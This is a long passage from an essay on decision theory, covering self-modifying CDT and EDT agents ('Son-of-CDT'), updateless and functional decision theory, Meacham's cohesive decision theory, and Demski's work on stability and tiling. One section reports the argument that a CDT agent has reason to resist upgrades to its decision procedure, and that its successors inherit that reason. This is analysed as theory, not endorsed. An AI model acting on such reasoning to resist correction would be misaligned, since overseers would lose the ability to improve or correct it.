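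Once in the car, the traveller knows that it has the ride, so q and r are both 1 and paying would lose $1,000 without gaining anything. The knowledge limit matters here because the traveller already knows the prediction, whereas in case (d) of Omega's game it mattered because the agent already knew the result of the coin toss. Arriving in town gives the traveller no further reason to refuse.

The answers for the car assume that the driver won't look again. Suppose instead that she keeps checking her passenger and would leave it at the roadside if she saw that it would refuse to pay. What she sees later then depends on the policy the traveller installs now, so both travellers would install the paying policy, provided the remaining risk of losing the ride is large enough to be worth paying $1,000 to avoid.

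### What decision theorists say about Son-of-CDT

Arbital describes Son-of-CDT in terms of logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes functional decision theory. On this account, if a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7am, its successor treats correlations formed after 7am as LDT would and earlier ones as CDT would. In Arbital's example, the successor faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. It takes one box if Omega based its prediction on a scan at 8am, and both boxes if the scan was at 6am. Omega is no less informed in the second case, since it can work out from the 6am scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and what it will then do.

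The same split appears when the agent is copied. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. At time 1, a CDT agent will make itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it won't make the change at time 3, because it then treats the other copy's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed, and expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting.

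The agent wants the same thing at both times. Soares and Fallenstein explain the change by saying that an agent's goals alone don't determine what it is trying to maximise. It also needs a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, and a CDT agent does this afresh each time from its current standpoint. At any given time, it would like its future self to always use its present standpoint.

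Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, tested both theories in programs that make a series of choices. In one problem, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The CDT agent buys the contract only if it can do so before the prediction. The fine exceeds the $1,000 in the extra box, so the agent would then take one box and can expect to end with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. After the prediction, the contract would be a waste of money. The EDT agent never buys it, because it will take one box anyway.

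In another of their problems, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The EDT agent avoids looking because it knows it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents, so looking would be evidence that the million is missing. Everitt and colleagues gave this agent no way to bind itself, so it could only plan around its later choices. If it could rewrite itself before looking, it could install a policy of taking one box whatever it saw, and then look without harm.

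These results fit the derivation, but Arbital's summary needs one correction. In case (d), Son-of-CDT refuses to pay even if Omega scans it at 8am, because it knew at 7am how the coin had fallen. The summary mentions only when a correlation formed, which could suggest that Son-of-CDT pays in every game where the scan comes after 7am. It would be more exact to say that Son-of-CDT acts like an LDT agent whose starting probabilities are those of 7am, but only towards predictions that the rewriting can influence.

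Even this description assumes that other agents respond only to how the successor behaves. Arbital describes Upsilon, who fills the box only for agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon often enough, and nobody else of importance, would modify itself to choose alphabetically. CDT allows any self-modification that has good effects. The successor resembles an LDT agent because of the kind of predictors in these problems.

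### Causal dependence and clock time

The 7am boundary is a convenient simplification, because a CDT agent cares whether a prediction depends causally on the rewriting, not when it is made. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. An event can happen after 7am without being causally downstream of that creation.

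Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6am and uses the scan at 9am to predict what the agent will do. The agent rewrites itself at 7am, two hours before the prediction, but nothing it does then affects the scan, so son-of-CDT refuses to pay. Distance can have the same result. Light from the agent takes about five hours to reach Pluto, so a predictor there who works from an old scan at 9am can't yet have received any sign of what happened at 7am.

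This makes Son-of-CDT treat equally good predictors differently. Suppose one predictor has a complete scan of the agent taken a minute before 7am, and another watches the agent after it has rewritten itself. Both can forecast its behaviour perfectly, and the scan contains everything needed to work out what the second predictor sees. Son-of-CDT will still pay only the predictor who watches. It is also vulnerable to anyone who kept a copy of its original code, including the blackmailer in Soares and Fallenstein's paper.

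Some predictions are settled too early for any commitment an agent makes during its life to affect them. In Meacham's example, the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives another example, in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth.

The exception is again an agent that thinks it might be the copy inside Omega's simulation. According to the same paper, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more if the agent is the copy and cares about what the real one receives, and $1,000 less if it is real. A CDT agent would then take one box if it thought it had slightly more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the copy. The same reasoning could lead it to install the paying policy in case (c), if Omega's simulation includes the moment of rewriting. The table assumes that the agent is sure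 it is real.

### Why a CDT agent would not install full LDT

A LessWrong contributor challenged Arbital's account of Son-of-CDT by imagining a CDT agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent can keep control, hand over to the mixed procedure that Arbital describes, or hand over to a successor that follows LDT towards everyone, including those who made their predictions before 7am. The LDT successor would collect more resources in problems that began before the handover and could turn them into more paperclips. The contributor thought the original agent would create this successor, since doing so is enough to bring about the extra paperclips.

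The contributor accepted that a CDT agent would never bind *itself* to follow LDT about correlations that already existed, but thought that building a successor might be different. Another participant replied that an agent that can change its code at will can be thought of as a series of agents, each choosing the next. Neither CDT nor LDT treats a change to the agent itself differently from a change made in a separate machine. The paperclip agent would therefore judge the successor as it would judge a change to itself.

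The argument fails because of how a CDT agent estimates what the LDT successor would earn. Suppose that Omega made its prediction from a scan at 6am, and let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. It expects the two possible successors to earn:

Full LDT: p × $1,000,000

Son-of-CDT: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The probability p is the same in both lines because neither successor can change what Omega did at 6am, so the agent expects Son-of-CDT to get $1,000 more, whatever p is. Agents that install full LDT do usually find the box full, since Omega foresaw that they would install it. An EDT agent would take this into account at 7am. A CDT agent regards it as a fact about the sort of agent it already was, not something it can bring about by its choice of successor.

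The contributor then explained that the original argument had relied on the unstated assumption that creating the successor would make Omega revise its prediction and put the million in the box. Full LDT would earn the million if Omega did so. But the handover would then have causally affected the new prediction, so Son-of-CDT would also take one box and earn the million. From the CDT agent's point of view, full LDT therefore ties with Son-of-CDT if Omega revises its prediction and loses to it by $1,000 if Omega doesn't. A CDT agent would have reason to install full LDT only if full LDT had some other advantage, such as being easier to build or being a simpler program that other agents would trust more.

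### The successor of an EDT agent

An EDT agent that rewrites itself produces a successor, which might be called Son-of-EDT. It is closer to fully updateless than Son-of-CDT, since it will honour a deal with someone who scanned the original agent long before that agent could change itself. But it is still not updateless about anything the agent had learned by 7am. For an agent with limited computing power, this includes what it had worked out as well as what it had seen.

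A case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how much can depend on a single piece of news. An agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the chief executive, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code learns whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a letter if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains these conditions and asks for $100 million.

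Once it has the letter, an EDT agent pays. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, which costs $150 million, while if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million. Before the letter arrives, the same agent would compare the two policies like this:

Policy of paying: expected loss = 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Policy of refusing: expected loss = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

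The difference arises because an agent that would pay receives the letter whenever there isn't a scandal, which is nearly always. An EDT agent that can modify itself in the morning will therefore rewrite itself to refuse if the letter is due in the afternoon, even if the researcher copied its code the week before. If the letter has already come at breakfast, it will pay. CDT agents don't have this problem, because they see that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

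Son-of-EDT differs from LDT in more than its later starting point, because an EDT agent also takes account of correlations that don't involve predictions or copies. The usual example is a parasite that makes infected people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so an EDT agent refrains, while an LDT agent pets the kitten.

Choosing a whole policy in advance may not fix this. Everitt and colleagues compared two EDT agents in a version where the agent might meet a kitten later and could first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The agent that treated only its next act as evidence went to the doctor. The agent that treated its whole policy as evidence took the fact that it would not pet a kitten as a sign that it was healthy, so it skipped the doctor. Son-of-EDT would make a similar mistake permanently if its choice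 of policy at 7am was itself correlated with infection. Committing early protects an EDT agent from acting on unwelcome news that hasn't yet arrived, but it can also lead the agent to choose a policy only because choosing it would be good news.

### Later successors keep the same moment

Son-of-CDT may go on to build other agents or rewrite itself again. According to Arbital, all these later agents will keep the same cutoff, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the new code. No matter how much later they were created, they will honour predictions causally downstream of that moment and disregard the rest.

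The policy installed at 7am also covers what the successor builds. Suppose Omega scans the successor at 8am, the successor builds a replacement at noon, and Omega plays the game with the replacement at 1pm based on the 8am scan. A replacement that treated noon as its starting point would refuse to pay, since the scan was over by then. Omega would have foreseen this at 8am, so the agent would have lost the $10,000 on heads. The policy that looked best at 7am therefore includes building only replacements that will pay. An ordinary CDT agent that first gained the power to rewrite itself at noon would have left the 8am scan out of its commitments.

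Delay therefore hurts a CDT agent. The longer it waits, the more predictions it can no longer influence, and anything it learns in the meantime may rule out further deals, as it would for an EDT agent. If the agent uses its power at 7am only to bind itself in one particular game, its behaviour in all other games will still depend on when it rewrites itself more generally.

Later changes won't bring back the deals the agent left out either. Suppose that at 8am a programmer offers Son-of-CDT an upgrade that would make it pay in case (c), where Omega scanned it at 6am and has yet to toss the coin. Judged from 7am, the upgrade gives up an expected $50 for no return, so the successor will turn it down. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent has reason to resist certain attempts to improve its decision procedure. Its successors inherit that reason, along with the time from which they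 judge upgrades.

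## The view that an agent should act as if it had committed at the start

An agent that rewrites itself at 7am judges everything it does afterwards from the standpoint it had at 7am. A fully updateless agent judges its actions from the prior it had before it observed anything, whether or not it ever rewrites itself. It pays Omega on Wednesday even if it heard on Monday evening that the coin had landed tails.

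### The rule

Let P₀ be the agent's original prior. Let w stand for everything about a world that does not depend on the agent's policy, such as how a coin falls or whether a driver misreads a face. Let U(w, π) be the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The agent scores each policy by

value of π = Σ P₀(w) × U(w, π)

and picks the one with the highest score. It then looks up the act that this policy assigns to the observation it has actually made, and performs that act.

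The agent can hear of Omega for the first time on Wednesday, do the calculation on the spot and pay. LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory describes an agent that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

The formula treats π as the agent's policy wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so a prediction made on Monday can depend on a choice made on Wednesday. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines that sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. Likewise, an agent that imagines refusing to pay has to imagine that a competent predictor foresaw the refusal.

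### A traveller already in town and a coin that fell long ago

For the traveller in the desert, the only thing that varies independently of its policy is whether the driver reads its face correctly.

| World | Prior probability | If the policy is to pay | If the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reads the traveller correctly | 0.99 | rescued, pays: $999,000 | left in the desert: $0 |
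| Driver misreads the traveller | 0.01 | left in the desert: $0 | rescued, keeps the fare: $1,000,000 |
| Value of the policy | | $989,010 | $10,000 |

Once in town, the traveller knows nobody left it in the desert. A CDT or EDT agent therefore ignores the two outcomes of $0, compares $999,000 with $1,000,000 and keeps the fare. A fully updateless agent still includes all four outcomes in the sum, so it pays.

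Paying is still the better policy even if the traveller never expected to be stranded. If its original prior gave being stranded a one-in-a-million chance, the advantage of paying shrinks from $979,010 to about 98 cents. The rest of the traveller's life contributes equally to both policies, as long as nobody else rewards or punishes the traveller for being someone who would pay. A prior that gave enough weight to demons who enrich agents that refuse to pay could reverse the result.

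Suppose Omega's coin fell tails ten years ago, some time after the agent came into existence, and the agent has known the result for nine years. Paying loses $100 by the agent's present probabilities, but the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 by its original prior, as it was before the toss.

The agent won't accept every offer of this form, however. If the prize on heads were only $50, the paying policy would be worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25, and the agent would refuse to pay. It would also refuse if the prize were $10,000 but its prior gave heads only a 1 in 200 chance, because the policy would then be worth −$49.50.

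### How Wei Dai arrived at the rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treated the question as a problem of program design. A decision-making program S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The physical world is a larger program that runs S at certain points, and S may be unsure which of many such programs it belongs to. To evaluate Y, S traces what would happen in every world-program that runs S on X or contains anything that logically depends on the result.

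Counterfactual mugging then takes a few lines of code. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the world-program runs S and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on tails and adds $10,000 if the predicted answer is to pay. (Dai reverses heads and tails.) Against a perfect predictor, paying leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. S's response to learning that the coin fell tails also determines the payoff on heads, so S has no reason to leave heads out of the calculation.

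Dai's agent still uses evidence. In his second example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent updating by Bayes' rule would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when the response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where the agent observes something else.

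A commenter on Dai's post suggested another way to picture the rule. With enough time, the program's creator could have written out a giant table with the best output for every possible input. On receiving X, the program works out what the creator would have written beside X and returns that. It pays Omega because paying was the better entry given what the creator expected when writing the program. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

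### Choosing policies instead of acts

Dai's original version stopped updating on observations but still chose one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it beside the version that replaced it. Let E be a complete history of what all the world-programs do, and let M be the probability that the agent's "mathematical intuition" gives to that history:

First version: value of answering Y to input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

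Second version: value of policy f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Under the second version, the agent settles on a complete policy before it considers X, and then reads off the answer.

Dai made the change in February 2010, after finding that the first version could fail to coordinate with itself. In his example, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A. If it assumes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry their choices would match whatever copy 1 did, so it expects nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 would choose B, then by symmetry either choice earns $10, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

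An agent that chooses policies compares four of them: A for both numbers, B for both, A for 1 and B for 2, and the reverse. The last two each earn $10. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way and choose different letters.

The difficulty can also arise when the answers ought to match. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose it sees heads and assigns probability s to asking for $10 on tails. Asking for $10 is then worth $10 × s and asking for $20 is worth $20 × (1 − s), so it asks for $10 if s is above two-thirds. An agent choosing between whole policies sees that asking for $20 however the coin lands is best.

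Neither problem affects a single mugging or a single ride. Only one observation calls for a costly act in these cases, and both versions of Dai's theory pay. Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT in terms of single outputs for this reason. They say they would prefer to define it over policies, but that the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT and EDT agents, given notice of the transparent-box problem, would both precommit to leaving the $1,000. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. An agent that relies on precommitment has to recognise each game in time and find a way to bind itself. This can use up resources, as it did for the agent that bought the $300,000 contract in Everitt and colleagues' tests.

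Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about information. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it expects that seeing the contents will cost it the million. They find it alarming that an agent should expect to be worse off for learning more. An agent that acts as it would have precommitted to act has no reason to buy the blindfold.

Proponents of this view also use precommitment to tell which correlations an agent should take into account. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. One would take effect before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and make the agent take one box. The other would take effect before the cancer spreads and make it give up smoking. The agent signs the first because doing so will cause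 the predictor to fill the box, and rejects the second because signing won't affect the lesion. An FDT agent behaves as though it had been offered both contracts, so it takes one box and smokes. Standard EDT recommends taking one box but not smoking.

The objection about cost is weaker for an agent that can rewrite itself, because one general rewrite can replace all the separate contracts. The need for foresight is a more serious problem, because planning doesn't help with a prediction made before the agent could change itself. But someone who thinks only actual commitments bind can reply that precommitting is rational because it influences the prediction, while paying on Wednesday does not.

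Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments get their force from a third: agents who act this way get more of what they want. Their case therefore depends on whether rationality should be judged by comparing kinds of agent instead of the acts open to one agent in one situation. Schwarz denies that it should. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to avoid the dispute by treating the same recommendations as ways to cooperate with one's past self, which a person might have reason to do whichever decision theory is correct.

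### The rule in causal graphs

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli work out which steps separate this rule from CDT and EDT. They represent a decision problem as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. In the transparent-box problem, one arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the boxes before it chooses. They add a node for the agent's policy and let the prediction depend on it. Writing a for the act, x for the observation and E for expected utility, the three theories rank options by:

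EDT: E(U | a, x)

CDT: E(U | do(a), x)

FDT: E(U | do(π))

Here "do" marks an intervention, which sets one variable directly and leaves its causes unchanged. An updateless CDT agent has to evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it sees. Neither change is enough alone. If an agent compares policies while taking into account that it sees a full box, the million is there whichever policy it considers, so it takes both boxes. If it disregards what it sees but intervenes only on its act, the prediction stays the same, so it again takes both. FDT adds arrows for logical dependence to updateless CDT's graph of physical dependence, so that intervening on the agent's policy also changes the policy of anyone running the same code.

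With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a CDT or EDT agent that hasn't committed can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (The paper prints $1,000,000 in the last term, which would make the total $10,990.) A binding commitment to leave the $1,000 raises this to $990,010. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that hasn't committed but acts as if it had can expect the same amount, because the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen that too. These are expected values before the prediction, whereas an agent already looking at a full box is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

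Treating whether to update and what kind of dependence to count as separate questions gives six theories. In the table's last column, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against another agent with identical source code.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defects |
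| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defects |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperates |

Updateless CDT takes one box here. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein described also chose policies by their causal effects and ignored its observations, but it disregarded predictions based on code it could no longer change. The two agents differ in when they suppose they choose their policies. MacDermott and colleagues treat the policy as already in place when the predictor examines the agent, so changing the policy changes the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein have the agent choose its policy now, when the scan may already be over. An agent can therefore follow the rule in purely causal terms if it evaluates its policy as though the policy had been in place from the start. This is enough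 for Omega and the driver, who examine the agent itself, but not for the twin, because the agent's policy doesn't cause the twin's. To cooperate with the twin, the agent has to imagine their shared source code producing a different policy in both of them.

The graphs also help with the infallible driver, who would never bring a refuser to town. Some agents make it impossible to predict simply what they will do. For example, an agent might leave the $1,000 only when the large box is empty. If the predictor expects it to leave the $1,000, she fills the box and it takes both. If she expects it to take both, she leaves the box empty and it leaves the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having her predict what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing, which is a fact about its policy. A traveller's policy includes what it would do in town even if it never gets there,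 so an infallible driver can correctly predict that it would refuse in town and leave it in the desert.

FDT has an unsolved problem that EDT and CDT do not. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one means reasoning from an impossibility. MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could answer such questions. Dai's "mathematical intuition" was a placeholder for the same missing method. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Updateless EDT avoids the problem because it needs only correlations between policies and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from FDT only in disputed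 cases such as the smoking lesion.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

A similar rule appeared in academic philosophy at almost the same time. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's counterfactual mugging to March 2009 and Dai's post to August. Meacham's draft, dated May of that year, proposes what he then called committal decision theory and later renamed cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to follow the strategy s with the highest value of

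Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief, and iu for its initial utilities. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and each problem includes the beliefs the agent would then have. What the agent learns can therefore change what it does without changing which strategy it follows. The expression ic(w : s) can be read evidentially, as the credence in w given that the agent follows s, or causally, as the credence that w would come about if it did.

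In Meacham's theory, the initial credences could be the agent's actual first credences, the ones it ought to have had with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. A second version of the theory is for agents that no longer know their initial credences or whose values have changed. It uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences the agent thinks it might have had. None of these versions requires willpower, foresight or an actual commitment, and Meacham contrasts them on this point with the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen.

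The evidential version gives the same answers as Dai's theory in the cases of the driver, the transparent boxes and Omega. The causal version should give a different answer when the prediction was made before the agent existed, because the agent's strategy could not have influenced the prediction.

The evidential version also helps in a betting problem that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Whichever it is told, an EDT agent prefers the Red Sox bet, because it would win $2 rather than $1 or lose $1 rather than $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. An agent that judges strategies by its initial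 credences bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

Meacham thinks his theory has counterintuitive consequences of its own. One is that the evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million, a recommendation Yudkowsky and Soares count as a merit of FDT. Another involves an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. The theory evaluates each strategy as if she were certain to follow it, so it recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Assuming certainty may be reasonable for a program that cannot depart from its policy, but it leads to bad advice for a person who can.

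### Two reasons to pay

The rule requires the same calculation about whether to pay the driver and whether to pay Omega, even though the traveller who pays benefits from being disposed to pay and the agent that pays Omega on tails does not.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski calls cases where the deciding agent gains "all-upside" and cases like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. Deciding from an earlier standpoint makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to possible versions of the agent that it no longer believes are real, and whether the policy is an improvement depends entirely on the prior. Two agents who agree on every fact about Omega's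 game can disagree about paying if one originally gave heads an even chance and the other gave it one chance in 200. They could not disagree in this way about an infallible driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because she rescues everyone who would pay and no one who would refuse.

Suppose the driver in the hitchhiker case is right only 99% of the time. A traveller with a policy of paying reaches town only if the driver read it correctly, in which case a refuser would have died. A refuser reaches town only if the driver misread it, in which case a payer would have died. Each is better off for having its policy. So a traveller in town that hasn't yet decided has to use the prior, which makes a correct reading 99 times as likely as a mistake, rather than ask which policy served it well.

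Threats are also mixed-upside. In an example from LessWrong, Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $20 and revenge costs another $100, and that Bob steals from vengeful people 5% of the time and from everyone else 90% of the time. A policy of revenge costs her 0.05 × $120 = $6 on average, while letting thefts go costs 0.9 × $20 = $18, so under the rule she should take revenge. But if Bob does steal from her, she spends $100 on a deterrent that has already failed, and the benefit goes to versions of her he didn't steal from.

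A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* objected that in both of Demski's cases the gains go to different possible selves. In the commenter's view, the difference is that the agent facing Omega exists whatever it does, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can mean that the agent's situation never arises. Another participant agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In all-upside cases, committing rules out some possible worlds, which is definitely an improvement, while in mixed-upside cases it is a gamble.

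Demski thinks theories can secure the gains in all-upside cases without paying in mixed-upside cases, and gives a proposal called asymptotic decision theory as an example. He doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse. He finds it plausible that agents need a separate mechanism for each kind of case, with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and some compromise for mixed-upside ones. Someone who pays the driver and refuses Omega may therefore be acting on the principle that being a payer has to benefit the one who pays.

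An agent needs some other reason to pay Omega, and Dai's formulation contains one. He represents an agent's preferences by a utility function and a set of probabilities for the world-programs, so the probabilities partly describe what the agent cares about. On this reading, an agent that learns the coin fell tails pays the $100 because it still cares about what happens on heads. An agent that cares only about the world it finds itself in has different preferences, and the formula gives it no reason to change them.

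## Whether consistency requires keeping commitments never made

Some people argue that consistency over time requires an agent to pay Omega, even if it has no special concern for what happens on heads. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that if an agent is offered a change today that will make it pay in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, it should accept on ordinary expected-utility grounds. The commenter concludes that a consistent agent must be fully updateless, and that studying inconsistent theories is a waste of time because an AI won't keep them for long.

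### The argument from stability

Suppose an agent counts as stable if it never has a motive to change its own decision procedure. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that foresees acting against the policy it now thinks best has a motive to rewrite itself.
2. A stable agent never has such a motive.
3. So a stable agent follows the policy it thought best at every earlier moment, including its first.
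4. At its first moment, the agent would have thought it best to pay Omega on tails.
5. So a stable agent pays.

The first premise is too broad. Demski points out that if Omega threatened everything an agent valued unless it turned itself into a different kind of agent, the agent would want to change even though nothing was wrong with its reasoning. He suggests counting an agent as inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that come from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. Learning how a coin landed is such a change, so the narrower premise still covers Omega's game.

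The conclusion follows for an agent that has always been stable, but the CDT agent that Omega scanned on Monday has not been. On Tuesday it rewrites itself as Son-of-CDT, which never acts against the policy it thinks best. Son-of-CDT is therefore stable from Tuesday onwards, yet it still refuses to pay on Wednesday. An agent that had always been stable would pay, but that gives Son-of-CDT no reason to pay, just as someone who would be rich if they had always saved has no reason to spend as though they had.

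Stability also gives no reason to prefer Son-of-CDT or a fully updateless agent over the other. Each would judge, by its own standards, that changing into the other was a loss, so neither would change. Even an agent with absurd starting probabilities could be stable, as long as it judged every policy by them and never revised them.

### Agents that trust their later selves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent is stable. They say an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify that other self, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if the earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. CDT fails to tile because of Newcomb's problem. Earlier research on tiling studied agents that had to prove their actions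 acceptable, which was an obstacle because Löb's theorem limits what a logical system can prove about its own proofs. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle.

Each agent in the paper has a policy that assigns an act to each observation, which includes the agent's memories. Some acts are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. For every self-modification, there is another act that looks the same but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that could alter its circuits with a soldering iron could also pretend to, and an onlooker couldn't tell the difference.

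Demski and colleagues prove three main results about the two versions of Dai's updateless theory, one that chooses a whole policy and one that chooses a single act. They describe these results as mathematical sketches.

| What the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A whole policy | Policies with the same outward behaviour have the same value | It doesn't prefer any policy that includes self-modification |
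| One act at a time | The same, and if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its acts | It doesn't prefer any act of self-modification |
| One act at a time | Five narrower assumptions | It doesn't prefer any act of self-modification |

The proof for whole policies is short. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. By assumption the two have the same value, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at the outset and never has to trust a later self's judgement. A realistic agent can't predict everything it will decide, so it needs a more general reason to trust itself. They also dislike the second result, which rests on something close to the assumption that the agent's own decisions are good.

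The third result comes closer to what they want, at the price of these assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as pretending to, if it would respond in the same way anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice of the best act to turn out at least as well as the best combination of acts it could specify now.
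- The agent is certain that the act it would judge best by itself for a later observation is also the best one to combine with its present choice.
- The agent is certain that it follows this decision procedure, although it may not know which acts the procedure will choose.

Together these assumptions mean that the agent can't do better by forcing a later act than by leaving the choice to its later self. The third assumption is demanding, and Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski mentions an idea of Scott Garrabrant's for improving the theorems by having instances of the agent communicate, which he had begun to pursue.

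None of the theorems requires an agent to keep commitments it never made. Demski and colleagues restrict the decision problems so that a self-modification can't change an act the agent has already taken. More importantly, each theorem assumes an agent that already judges everything by one fixed set of probabilities, and the proofs don't depend on where those probabilities came from. They could be the ones an EDT agent held when it rewrote itself on Tuesday. If the agent already knew by then that the coin had fallen tails, it would satisfy the whole-policy theorem and still refuse to pay on Wednesday.

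Even the forward-looking result is open to dispute. Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* calls the stability of updateless decision theory a conjecture, and a commenter argued that the conjecture was probably false for updateless EDT. An agent's later decision is a different event from its present one, so it may correlate with different things. Under the agent's prior, its later choice might be evidence about the behaviour of distant agents even if its present choice is not. The present agent would then want to stop its later self from basing its choice on those correlations.

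Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, and that this one assumes a later act correlates with the same things as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He thought this was a big assumption but the sort he would expect to need, since the two differ only in how the agent reaches the same behaviour. The commenter doubted that it would often hold. A human deciding how to program an AI probably reasons like other humans, whereas a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later probably reasons like other superintelligences. *Understanding Trust* rules out such cases with its assumption about outward behaviour, so its theorems don't answer the objection.

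### Keeping one set of probabilities for good

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, thinks stability requires an agent to give up a lot. An agent that builds a successor commits itself to a policy for the whole future. Soto argues that if the successor is to be identical to the agent, the agent must decide by its current prior and keep that prior permanently. By this argument, an agent on Tuesday would freeze its Tuesday probabilities, but the argument gives it no reason to return to those it had before Monday.

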